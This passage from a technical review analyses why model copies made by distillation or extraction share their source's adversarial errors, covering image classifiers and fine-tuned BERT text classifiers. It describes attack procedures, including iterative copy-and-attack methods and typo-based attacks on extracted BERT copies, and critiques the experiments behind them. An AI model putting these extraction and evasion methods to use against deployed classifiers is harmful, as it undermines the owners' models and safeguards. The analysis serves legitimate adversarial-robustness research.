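To explain inheritance, we need to know why training on the source's answers would move the copy's boundary towards the source's. Ojha and colleagues propose that the source's class probabilities reveal how far each training picture lies from the source's boundary. A copy that matches those probabilities must then preserve the distances.

In a linear classifier with two classes, the probability of a class rises steadily with its score, so the probability reveals the score. Take a source that measures two features of an input and has the score x₁ + x₂ − 1. At the inputs (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), its scores are −1, 1 and 1. A copy with the score v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + c must satisfy three equations:

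c = −1, 2v₁ + c = 1, 2v₂ + c = 1.

The only solution is v₁ = v₂ = 1 and c = −1, so the copy is identical to the source. An independent model trained on the same three inputs only has to produce scores with the correct signs. For example, the score 7x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives −1, 13 and 1, which classifies all three correctly. The cosine between this model's weights and the source's is 0.8, compared with 1 for the copy.

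Ojha and colleagues also describe this geometrically. They draw a circle around each input, just large enough to touch the source's boundary. The copy's boundary must touch every circle too, while an independent model's boundary only has to separate the two classes. If the source returns only its top label, the copy has no circles to match, so the argument no longer determines where the copy's boundary lies.

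The classifier with black corner pixels showed that ordinary pictures may not provide enough independent equations to determine every weight. The linear proof still explains how the copy can learn where the boundary is without training on any input from the other side, which the definition of transfer does not explain.

A copy can match a deep network's probabilities without matching its distances to the decision boundary. An input's distance to the boundary, or margin, is roughly the score (the top class's lead over the next class) divided by the size of the score's gradient. If the source has a score of 2 and a gradient of size 1, its margin is about 2. A copy with the same score and a gradient of size 4 would have a margin of about 0.5. The two gradients could also point in different directions.

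Other nearby queries limit this freedom because the copy must match the source's scores on them too, but they limit it mainly in the directions in which ordinary pictures differ from one another. An adversarial change may be in a direction that the queries hardly cover, as brightening the corners was in the linear example.

Ojha and colleagues tested whether the idea applies to networks. They trained the teacher on ordinary MNIST digits, digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-Color) and digits pasted onto patches of photographs (MNIST-M). The students had the same architecture but trained only on the ordinary digits. To compare two networks, they drew a plane through three random test images, recorded both networks' answers across it and measured how much the regions with each label overlapped. A value of 1 means the regions are identical, and each figure in the table is an average over 50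 planes.

| Test images | Independent student | Matched probabilities | Matched middle layer | Matched late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

The students that matched probabilities moved only slightly closer to the teacher on ordinary digits but much closer on coloured ones. But the teacher had trained on coloured digits, and the independent student had not. Distillation also made the students more accurate on coloured digits, and two accurate models agree more often whether or not one got its boundary from the other. A fairer control would be an independent student that had also learned to classify coloured digits.

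Two other findings avoid this problem. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues introduced the overlap measure in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). Ojha and colleagues report that this paper and an earlier study of distillation found that a student trained to match its teacher's probabilities had a boundary more like the teacher's than an independent student did. All the networks had trained on the same data, and the comparison covered points from that data. Ojha and colleagues' own ImageNet experiments tested pictures reduced to their edges, which neither the teacher nor the students had trained on. A VGG19 teacher and an independent ResNet18 agreed on 12% of these pictures, and some methods of distillation raised agreement to 30% or more. A teacher's answers to ordinary photographs can therefore affect how a copy treats very different pictures.

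A plane through three images contains mixtures of those images, while an attack on the source moves a picture in a direction chosen from the source's gradient. Such planes therefore don't measure the boundary in the directions that matter most for adversarial errors. A more direct test would apply Tramèr and colleagues' measurement to the source, the copy and an independent model. From each picture, the experimenter would follow the source's adversarial direction and record where each network's answer changed. If Ojha and colleagues are right, the copy's boundary should usually lie closer to the source's than the independent model's does. Comparing the cosines between the three networks' gradients would show whether the copy had also learned the source's local slopes.

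### A guarantee for repeated copying

There is a proof of transfer for deep networks, but it concerns an attacker who keeps retraining the copy on altered versions of one picture. Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. Train a copy on the source's soft labels for a set of pictures that includes the chosen picture x.
2. Use PGD on the copy to find an adversarial example x′ within a distance δ of x.
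3. Send x′ to the source. If the source gives the same wrong label as the copy, the attack has succeeded. If not, add x′ and the source's answer to the training data, retrain the copy and attack it again.

They prove that some round of this procedure will produce an example that transfers with the same wrong label. The proof depends on four assumptions, in which η is a small number:

- Every copy gives the source's top class on all its training queries, and each of its class probabilities there is within η/4 of the source's.
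- Within δ of x, the difference between the copy's outputs and the source's changes at a rate of at most β per unit of distance, with the same β in every round.
- The attack finds an adversarial example for every copy within δ of x.
- On the example that transfers, the copy's highest class probability exceeds its second highest by more than 2η.

All the adversarial examples lie in a bounded region, so eventually a new one falls within η/(4β) of an earlier one. The current copy has trained on the earlier example, so its probabilities there are within η/4 of the source's. Between that example and the new one, the difference can grow by less than β × η/(4β) = η/4. The copy and the source therefore differ by less than η/2 in every class probability at the new example. The copy's top class leads by more than 2η there, so the source must have the same top class. Lukyanov and colleagues use a longer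 chain of inequalities that gives a bound of η on the difference, which is still sufficient.

The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption. If the source classified everything within δ of x correctly, the theorem's conclusion would be false, so at least one assumption would have to fail. The most natural failure would be that the attack no longer finds errors in a copy that has learned the source's correct answers. The theorem can therefore apply only where the source already has an adversarial example near x.

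The proof also sets no practical limit on the number of rounds. A standard volume argument limits the rounds to about (1 + 8βδ/η)ⁿ, where n is the number of values in the input, because the region can hold at most that many points spaced at least η/(4β) apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even if the required spacing were as large as δ, the limit would be 3³⁰⁷². The attack might succeed far sooner.

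The attack succeeded quickly in the experiments, which limited the change to each pixel to 0.05. The source was a ResNet50 with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lukyanov and colleagues needed an average of 32.8 queries to find the first adversarial example that fooled the source when they used a small convolutional copy that began with ten images. They needed 530 with a larger copy, a ResNet18.

The small copy's resemblance to the source probably doesn't explain its success. The reported success rate was already 66% after the first 10 queries, from which a network can learn very little about a ResNet50, and only 72% after 190. The source may have been easy to fool with changes of this size. Lukyanov and colleagues compared their method with other attacks, but not with the same small network trained on true labels, which would have shown how much the source's answers contributed.

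The guarantee requires soft labels and queries close to the picture under attack. It doesn't cover a copy trained once on ordinary photographs, so it can't explain the excess transfer that Ojha and colleagues measured in their distilled students.

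## Whether shared features explain inherited errors

Boundary geometry can predict when one change to a picture will fool two networks, but it does not explain why their boundaries lie close together in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the reason in the training data. Their argument has three premises:

1. Ordinary pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the picture can reverse.
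2. Training rewards only accuracy, so networks use these patterns as readily as they use ears or tails, and networks trained separately on similar data learn similar ones.
3. An attack that reverses such a pattern to fool one network also reverses it for the others, so they fail too.

They call these patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function φ that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · φ(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

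Suppose a feature is +1 on 90% of cats and −1 on the other 10%, and the reverse for dogs. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the allowed changes shift its value by at most 0.3, the worst-case average is 0.5 and the feature is robust. If they can shift it by 2, the worst-case average is −1.2, so an attacker can make the feature indicate the wrong class on average.

### The relabelling experiment

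To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could predict the label:

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for each training picture. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer".
3. They used PGD to alter each picture so that the network would give the target class. The total change had a straight-line length of at most 0.5, which is about 2 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the picture.
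4. They labelled the altered picture with its target class.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect". The table shows the new networks' accuracy on normal test pictures.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
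|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly all the altered pictures look mislabelled to a person. Yet the networks trained on them recognised normal pictures far more often than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

The next-class version gives the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible animals would call a normal cat a deer. But the new CIFAR-10 network gave the next class on only 16.2% of test pictures and the true class on 43.7%. It must have learned "deer" largely from the faint patterns that PGD had added to the cats, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of deer.

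The random version is weaker because the attack can also add a trace of the target's visible features. Goh (2019) tested this concern in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten simple features that small changes provably could not reverse.

A linear classifier trained on those features alone, using the random-target data, was right on 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures. Goh compares this with 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 network reached 63.3%. When trained on the next-class data, the linear classifier was right on only 6.8%, which is below chance, so visible features can't explain the accuracy of the network trained on that data.

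Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a source network they had trained to resist attacks. Small changes seldom altered that network's answer, so they added few features typical of the target class. A network trained on the resulting next-class pictures learned from the visible animals, as a person would, and so gave the true class on 5.8% of normal test pictures and the next class on 65.5%.

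### Learning and transfer across architectures

The experiment described so far supports the first premise. To test the others, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class pictures made with the ResNet-50. They also trained ordinary networks of each architecture and attacked them with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The better an architecture learned from the next-class pictures, the more often the adversarial examples transferred to it. The same relation held when they counted a transfer only if the attacked network gave the label the attacker had chosen.

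This result is what we would expect if the account is right. An architecture that can learn "deer" from the ResNet-50's perturbations probably uses similar patterns when it trains on real deer, so an attack that adds those patterns should fool it. But the result rests on only five points, and some architectures may be better at picking up faint patterns of any kind.

The account also explains why transfer can fail between two accurate networks. Tramèr and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which two models each receive a different, independent part of the input. Adversarial examples made against one would not fool the other, but examples made against a model that receives the whole input should fool both.

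The shared-features explanation concerns networks that learned from true labels, so it explains the independent model's transfer rate. It does not explain why a copy would fail more often. If the two models learned the same non-robust features from the same kind of pictures and used them equally, the excess transfer would be zero.

### What a copy would have to learn from the answers

To explain why a copy shares more of the source's errors than an independent model does, we must also assume that the copy learns from the source's answers how heavily the source relies on each feature. Suppose each picture has a robust feature r, such as ear shape, and a non-robust feature n, such as a faint texture. Both are usually +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The source's score is r + 3n, an independent model's score is 3r + n, and a positive score means "cat".

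Both models give a typical cat a score of 4. An attack that changes n from 1 to −1 lowers the source's score to −2 but the independent model's only to 2, so only the source misclassifies the cat. The error does not transfer even though both models use the same features. If a copy's score were 1.5r + 2.5n, the attack would lower it to −1, and the copy would make the same error as the source.

The copy can't learn these weights from typical pictures, where r and n are equal, because any two weights that add up to 4 give the same score. Queries on which the features disagree are more useful. For example, if a picture of a cat with clear ears and a slightly dog-like texture has r = 1 and n = −0.5, the source gives it a score of −0.5 and labels it "dog". To match that label, the copy must give n more than twice the weight of r, whereas an independent model trained on the true label, "cat", must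 give n less than twice the weight of r. Even a hard label can therefore provide information about the source's weighting, and the source's ordinary mistakes provide a good deal.

### Evidence that answers carry features

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a new network only on another network's mistakes. The first network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, classified 63.1% of test pictures correctly. Wallace used it to relabel the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures classified 49.7% of normal test pictures correctly.

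In another experiment, a digit classifier with 99.1% accuracy on MNIST labelled pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as digits. It might label a dress "8", for example. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91.0% of MNIST digits. Because it had never seen a digit, and the true clothing labels contain no information about digits, its ability to recognise them came from the first classifier's labels.

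This is direct evidence that answers can carry features, even on pictures from an unrelated task. It is weaker evidence for the claim about weighting, because a different digit classifier might have taught the new network equally well. Wallace measured accuracy on normal pictures but did not test whether the new network failed on the source's adversarial examples.

The colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues comes closer, because it compared two teachers and found that the students' reliance on colour depended on which teacher they had. But recolouring is a large, visible change, and a student might inherit its teacher's response to colour but not its response to faint patterns.

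Ilyas and colleagues also showed that one network's choice of features can affect another's adversarial errors, though the second network learned from altered pictures instead of the first network's answers. They adjusted a random training picture until it produced nearly the same activations, just before the first network's output, as another picture, and gave it that other picture's true label. They repeated this for the whole training set, once with an ordinary network and once with a robust one, then trained a new network on each resulting set in the ordinary way.

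| Network that guided the pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy under attack (length 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Robust | 85.4% | 48.2% |

The new networks behaved similarly on normal pictures but very differently under attack. An attacker who trains a copy on ordinary photographs doesn't have the kind of pictures these networks were trained on, so the result does not show that training on the original network's answers alone would have the same effect.

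Ojha and colleagues found excess transfer in distilled students, which fits the claim about weighting. This finding does not test the claim, however, because they did not identify the features that the students used or distill a student from a second, comparable source.

### A dispute over what the experiment shows

Wallace argues that the relabelling experiment is itself a form of distillation. The new network is trained on the classes that the source gave to the altered pictures, so it is a copy trained on hard labels with an unusual query set. On this reading, the new network's accuracy shows that information about the source leaked into the training set.

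Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answer that the new network could have a different architecture from the source, so it can't have copied the weights. They conclude that it must have learned features instead, which is their own hypothesis. If the adversarial examples had relied on features that were useless on real pictures, a network trained on them would have been useless on real pictures too.

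The reply succeeds for the first premise. What the new network learned from the source worked on real photographs, so the patterns must be in the data. But the source determined which patterns were included, by guiding PGD and confirming the labels. The experiment therefore can't show how many of them an independent model would have found, and that number determines how much of a copy's transfer counts as inherited.

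### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit one network's peculiarities. The attack used a ResNet18 source f, trained on CIFAR-10, and ten more ResNet18s, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different starting weights. For a picture x with true label y and target class t, it searched for a small change that lowers

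L(f, x, t) + (1/10) Σᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term pushes the source towards the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class, which discourages changes that would fool networks in general. Nakkiran tested the examples on newly trained ResNet18s that had not been used to make them, then used the examples in the next-class relabelling experiment.

In the table, transfer means that a new network gave the attacker's target class. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled examples gave the true class, or the next class, for normal test pictures.

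| Attack | Fooled the source | Transferred | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, per-pixel limit of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| PGD, total length of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, per-pixel limit of 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Non-transferring, total length of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring examples fooled the source almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real pictures. A network can therefore have adversarial errors that do not come from predictive patterns in the data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, extended the idea to networks with different architectures and made examples that fool chosen models but not others.

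Nakkiran also constructed a task with no non-robust features. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the pictures had the wrong label. A simple linear classifier could separate the two kinds and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But Nakkiran also trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of the pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of only 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorising wrong labels.

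Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing other faults would not remove them. They also count the failure to transfer as support, since examples without useful features should not transfer. When they added the new examples to their plot of learning against transfer, the resulting point fell on the trend line.

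The table gives some further support. Across the attacks, the share of true classes rises with the transfer rate: 2.5%, 2.8%, 23.7% and 33.2%. All the networks were ResNet18s, so differences in architecture can't explain this pattern, though they might explain the one in the comparison of five architectures.

Engstrom and colleagues also stress in their reply that networks trained on their next-class data followed the faint patterns more often than the visible animals (43.7% to 16.2%). This part of the reply is less secure, because with the per-pixel attack in Nakkiran, networks followed the visible animals more often (40.4% to 23.7%). The preference evidently depends on the attack and on details of training.

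The non-transferring examples help test whether copies inherit errors because they expose errors specific to one source. An independent model almost never shares these errors, so a copy that did would very likely have inherited them. Nakkiran did not test any network trained on the source's answers to ordinary pictures. The relabelled networks did train on the source's answers, since the source gave the next class to nearly every altered picture, but they learned the simpler rule of calling every cat a deer. Engstrom and colleagues take this as proof that matching a source on many inputs is not enough to recover its boundary. They are right, but the altered pictures were an extreme set of queries. Most of the source's answers to ordinary photographs agree with the visible object, so a copy trained on them has no such misleading rule to learn.

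### When the second model makes a different mistake

When an attack makes one network label a picture of a cat "dog", other networks often give the picture a different label, as Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks did. If the attack added the features of a dog, the other networks should label the picture "dog" too.

Differences in how models weight the same feature can account for this. Suppose a faint pattern is common in photographs of both dogs and deer, and two models each score a picture of a cat at 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" and "deer". Adding the pattern might leave the "cat" score unchanged but raise the source's scores to 3 for "dog" and 2 for "deer", and the independent model's to 2 and 3. Both models then misclassify the picture, the source as "dog" and the independent model as "deer". The third premise still holds if it predicts only that the other network will err.

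In this example, a copy with the source's weights and the independent model have the same transfer rate and differ only in their same-label transfer rate. An experiment that counts any change of answer, as Ojha and colleagues' did, could therefore miss part of what a copy learned.

But the same-label rate isn't a sure sign of copying. In the table, independently trained networks had a same-label rate of 82.5% under a targeted attack that could change each picture five times as much as Ilyas and colleagues allowed. A perfect copy could exceed that baseline by at most 17.5 points. Smaller changes, or examples chosen not to fool independent models, would provide a better test for inherited features.

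### Objections to shared features as a property of the data

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that adversarial examples made on a robust network transfer well. If non-robust features cause transfer, these examples should transfer poorly, because a robust network has learned to ignore those features.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports experiments in which adversarial examples made on robust classifiers fooled ordinary classifiers of other architectures more often than examples made on ordinary classifiers did. The paper proposes that this happens because robust features are more universal, so an attack that has to change them will affect more networks.

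As the limit ε increased further, success fell again and the advantage eventually disappeared. This may be why Fenaux and colleagues found that examples made on a strongly defended model did much less damage to undefended models. Transfer can evidently come from both robust and fragile features, so one cannot tell from a high transfer rate alone which kind two models share.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. It compared networks trained with different objectives, including ordinary classification and contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell pictures apart without class labels. Non-robust features taken from networks trained with one objective were of little use to networks trained with another, and adversarial examples transferred poorly between them. The usefulness of a non-robust feature therefore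 depends on the training objective as well as the data.

A copy that learns class labels has nearly the same objective as a classifier trained on true labels, so the objection does little to weaken the explanation of their shared errors. It does affect the choice of control, because an independent model trained with a different objective would share fewer errors with the source for that reason alone, making the copy's excess transfer look larger than it is.

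### Features stored in overlapping directions

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 500 units has only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can do so if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads feature j as

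aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other features i.

Interference is the sum of what other features add to the reading of a given feature because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are active. An attacker can activate many features slightly and choose the signs so that their effects add up. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading of j by 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, although nothing in the picture has changed much.

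Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which features share units, is linked to adversarial vulnerability. They used small networks that represent 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network could describe the activations as a sum of a few features. These descriptions were more accurate for robust ResNet18s, which suggests that their features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis say superposition should also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but they did not measure transfer in their experiments.

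Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predict in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that adversarial examples should transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same way. In their artificial task, a network receives some evidence for each of several classes and must identify the class with the most. The evidence passes through a layer with fewer units than there are classes, so the classes' directions have to overlap.

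One experiment varied which inputs tended to be active together and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of adversarial examples transferred. The rate rose to 33% when inputs came in linked pairs, and to 98% when a correlation across all the classes left only one good arrangement. These networks could still differ by a rotation of the whole arrangement, but a rotation does not change the overlaps between directions or the best attack.

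Their main experiments on image classifiers examined the structure of attacks, not transfer. These used vision transformers trained with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two units for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of unrelated classes, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten units. Networks trained from different seeds had similar overlaps, which would help explain why attacks transfer between them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this analysis relied on the overlaps in the final layer and did not recover the features stored in earlier ones.

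Superposition can be combined with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Both trace shared errors back to the data, but Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. Neither paper on superposition trained copies. In the artificial task, though, a short calculation shows what a copy could learn. The network is linear, so its class scores are z = Mx for some table of weights M. The best attack from class j to class k changes the input in the direction Mₖ − Mⱼ, the difference between two rows of M. Soft labels reveal this difference, because

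log(pₖ/pⱼ) = zₖ − zⱼ = (Mₖ − Mⱼ) · x.

If a copy matches the source's soft labels on as many independent queries as the input has values, it must have the same row differences as the source, and therefore the same best attacks. When the inputs are independent, such a copy could share nearly all of the source's adversarial errors, while separately trained networks share only 5%. When the inputs are most strongly correlated, separately trained networks already share 98%, so a copy could share only slightly more.

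### An experiment to separate data from answers

An experimenter could separate the two routes by planting features whose origin is known. For example, the task might be to tell cats from dogs, with two faint patterns, P and Q, added to every photograph, each with either a positive or a negative sign.

1. Train source A on photographs in which the sign of P nearly always matches the class and the sign of Q is random. Train source B on the same photographs with the roles of P and Q exchanged.
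2. Prepare new photographs in which both signs are random, and record each source's answers to them.
3. Train several copies of A, several copies of B and several independent models on these photographs, all with the same architecture and the same set of starting weights. The independent models receive the true labels.
4. Take test photographs that every model classifies correctly, reverse the sign of P, and keep those that now fool A. Measure the transfer rate to each group of models.
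5. Do the same with Q and source B.

In the new photographs, P helps predict A's answers but not the true label, so relying on it would not help the independent models. If reversing P makes the copies of A fail but not the copies of B, the copies of A learned to rely on P from A's answers. If both groups of copies fail more often than the independent models, some of the excess comes from distillation in general.

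The experimenter would then repeat the procedure with new photographs in which P matches the true class. The independent models can now learn P from the data, and the rise in their transfer rate measures the errors that models share through the data. Any remaining gap between their transfer rate and that of the copies of A measures what A's answers add. A third version, with neither pattern in the new photographs, would test whether A's answers can teach a feature that is absent from the queries. A model's owner might fear this after reading about the digits learned from clothing.

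Planted patterns are simpler than the features that networks find for themselves, so the last stage would use two ordinary source networks, A and B, that differ only in their random seeds. The experimenter would build two sets of adversarial examples against A, one with small PGD changes and one with Nakkiran's method, which is designed to avoid fooling independent models. Copies of A and copies of B would then be tested on both sets. If the copies of A failed more often, especially by giving the same wrong labels as A, this would show that training on A's answers had passed on errors particular to A. If both groups failed equally often, any excess over the failure rate of independent models would not depend on which source supplied the answers.

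## How architecture and starting weights affect transfer

In the experiment with planted patterns, every copy and every independent model has the same architecture and starting weights, because differences in either could change how many errors two networks share. "Similar architecture" can mean that two networks belong to the same family, such as convolutional networks or transformers, that they have equal numbers of layers and units, or that they begin training from the same weights, which is possible only if their layers match exactly. Many experiments change two or three of these at once.

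### Transfer as a measure of similarity

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used adversarial transfer to measure how alike 69 ImageNet classifiers were. All 69 had an accuracy between 79% and 83%, and the researchers left out distilled networks, so none was a copy of another. For each pair, A and B, they took pictures that both networks classified correctly and attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD, with a per-pixel limit of 8/255. If T(A→B) is the share of A's altered pictures that B misclassifies, the similarity score is

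ln max{ε, 100 × [T(A→B) + T(B→A)] / 2}.

The small constant ε prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. Under a perfect attack, a network compared with itself scores ln 100, or about 4.6. The formula averages the two directions, so the score doesn't show any difference between them.

The researchers also compared networks that shared an architecture but differed in their training. The percentages in the table are transfer rates converted back from the average scores. They are approximate, because averaging logarithms gives a slightly lower rate than averaging the rates directly.

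| Difference between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S (a small transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as data augmentation | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average over all pairs of the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes networks differ more than training does, but their figures only partly support this. Changing the training method alone lowered the figure for the ResNet-50s from 69% to 26%, a larger drop than from 26% to 15%. The 69 networks also differed in starting weights, settings and, to some extent, training methods, so architecture can't account for the whole gap between 69% and 15%.

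To find out which design choices mattered most, the researchers described each network by 13 components and fitted a statistical model to predict how similar two networks were from the components on which they differed. They then shuffled one component at a time and recorded how much the predictions changed. The network's family had the largest effect. The design of the first layer, which reads the image, mattered about as much as the activation function or the method of normalising signals between layers. Depth-wise convolution, a form of the usual filter that needs less computation, had little effect.

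These components tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Every pure transformer in the sample used the same normalisation and activation function. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that takes both from transformers, along with a first layer that cuts the image into patches. When the researchers sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity, ConvNeXt-T was in a group with several transformers, not with the ResNets.

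These scores give a rough baseline for copies. Under this attack, an independently trained ResNet-50 would fail on roughly 69% of the examples made on another ResNet-50, so even a perfect copy could have an excess transfer of only about 31 points. For two typical networks of different architectures, the maximum would be about 85 points. Matching the source's architecture can therefore raise a copy's transfer rate while lowering the maximum possible excess. A low baseline does not guarantee an excess, since Ojha and colleagues found no clear excess in ResNet copies of a transformer.

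Hwang and colleagues also distilled 25 small transformers, each from a different teacher's hard labels. Students of transformer teachers tended to perform better when their architecture was more similar to the teacher's (a correlation of 0.70, p = 0.078). With other teachers, students performed better when the architectures were less similar (−0.51, p = 0.030). Judging from the p-values, there were about seven teachers in the first group and 18 in the second, so the first correlation is very uncertain. The researchers suggest that a similar teacher is easier to follow, while a very different one keeps the student from overfitting. They measured the students' performance but not the errors students shared with their teachers, so the better students may have inherited either more errors or fewer.

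### Copies of digit classifiers

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) varied the architectures of both source and copy. They used five networks for MNIST digits, with one to five layers of weights, and trained every source and copy from scratch. Each copy learned from the source's answers to a few real digits and many artificial queries, which they made by using FGSM on the copy, as Papernot and colleagues had done. They then made adversarial examples on the copy, with a perturbation limit of 64/255, and tested them on the source.

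They report the transfer rate for each matched pair and the relative change for each mismatched pair. The table shows those changes as rates, each averaged over ten runs.

| Source | 1-layer copy | 2-layer copy | 3-layer copy | 4-layer copy | 5-layer copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99% | 99% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 layers | 19% | 65% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 layers | 12% | 12% | 78% | 40% | 37% |
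| 4 layers | 10% | 15% | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 layers | 5% | 5% | 11% | 17% | 16% |

A mismatch lowered the transfer rate in 19 of 20 cases, though in two of them the drop was less than 1% of the matched rate. Some of the lowest rates may not reflect any transfer, because random changes of the same size fooled the study's main digit classifier 7.5% of the time.

The networks with more layers are not always larger. The three-layer network has about 1.1 million parameters, more than twice as many as either of the deeper ones. The networks also differ in type: the one-layer network is a linear classifier, the two-layer network is fully connected, and the other three are convolutional. Among the convolutional networks, a mismatch in architecture halved the transfer to the three-layer source but made almost no difference between the four-layer and five-layer networks. The largest losses mostly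 occurred where the type of network differed as well.

Fidelity followed a different pattern. Copies simpler than the source agreed with it less on test digits, but more complex copies almost always agreed with it at least as well as matched copies did. An attacker who chose the copy with the highest fidelity could therefore get one whose adversarial examples transferred poorly.

Juuti and colleagues held the source fixed along each row, so differences within a row can't come from the source's own fragility. But each copy's gradients determined its artificial queries, so copies with different architectures also trained on different data. The experiment also had no independent models for comparison, so part of a matched copy's advantage may come from the similarity between any two networks of the same design.

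### Copies of text classifiers

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested transfer with text. BERT is a transformer that first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text (pretraining). A developer then trains it further for a particular task (fine-tuning). The four tasks in the study were judging the sentiment of Trustpilot reviews and of Yelp reviews, and identifying the topics of news articles and of blog posts. The copies learned from the source's soft labels on other texts.

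The attack used the copy's gradients to find the most influential words in a text and added typing errors to them. When the attacker used as many queries as the source had training examples, the source misclassified 36% to 65% of the altered texts, depending on the task. With five times as many queries, it misclassified 43% to 77%.

For comparison, the researchers ran three attacks that do not use gradients. The best of these succeeded 19% to 53% of the time with the smaller number of queries. The success rates of all three changed with the number of queries used to train the copy, which suggests that the attacker ran them on the copy too. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of a stronger attack rather than of training on the source's answers. An independent BERT, fine-tuned on true labels and attacked in the same way, would have been the relevant control.

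The researchers tested mismatched architectures on the news task. BERT-large is a bigger version of BERT-base, while RoBERTa and XLNet are other pretrained transformers.

| Source | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
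| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |

The first four rows are the most useful because they include both sizes of copy for each source. Matching the copy's size to the source's raised transfer by 16.6 points for BERT-large and 10.3 for BERT-base, although the copies' accuracy barely changed. The source changes in the last four rows, so lower rates there may only mean that RoBERTa and XLNet are less affected by typing errors.

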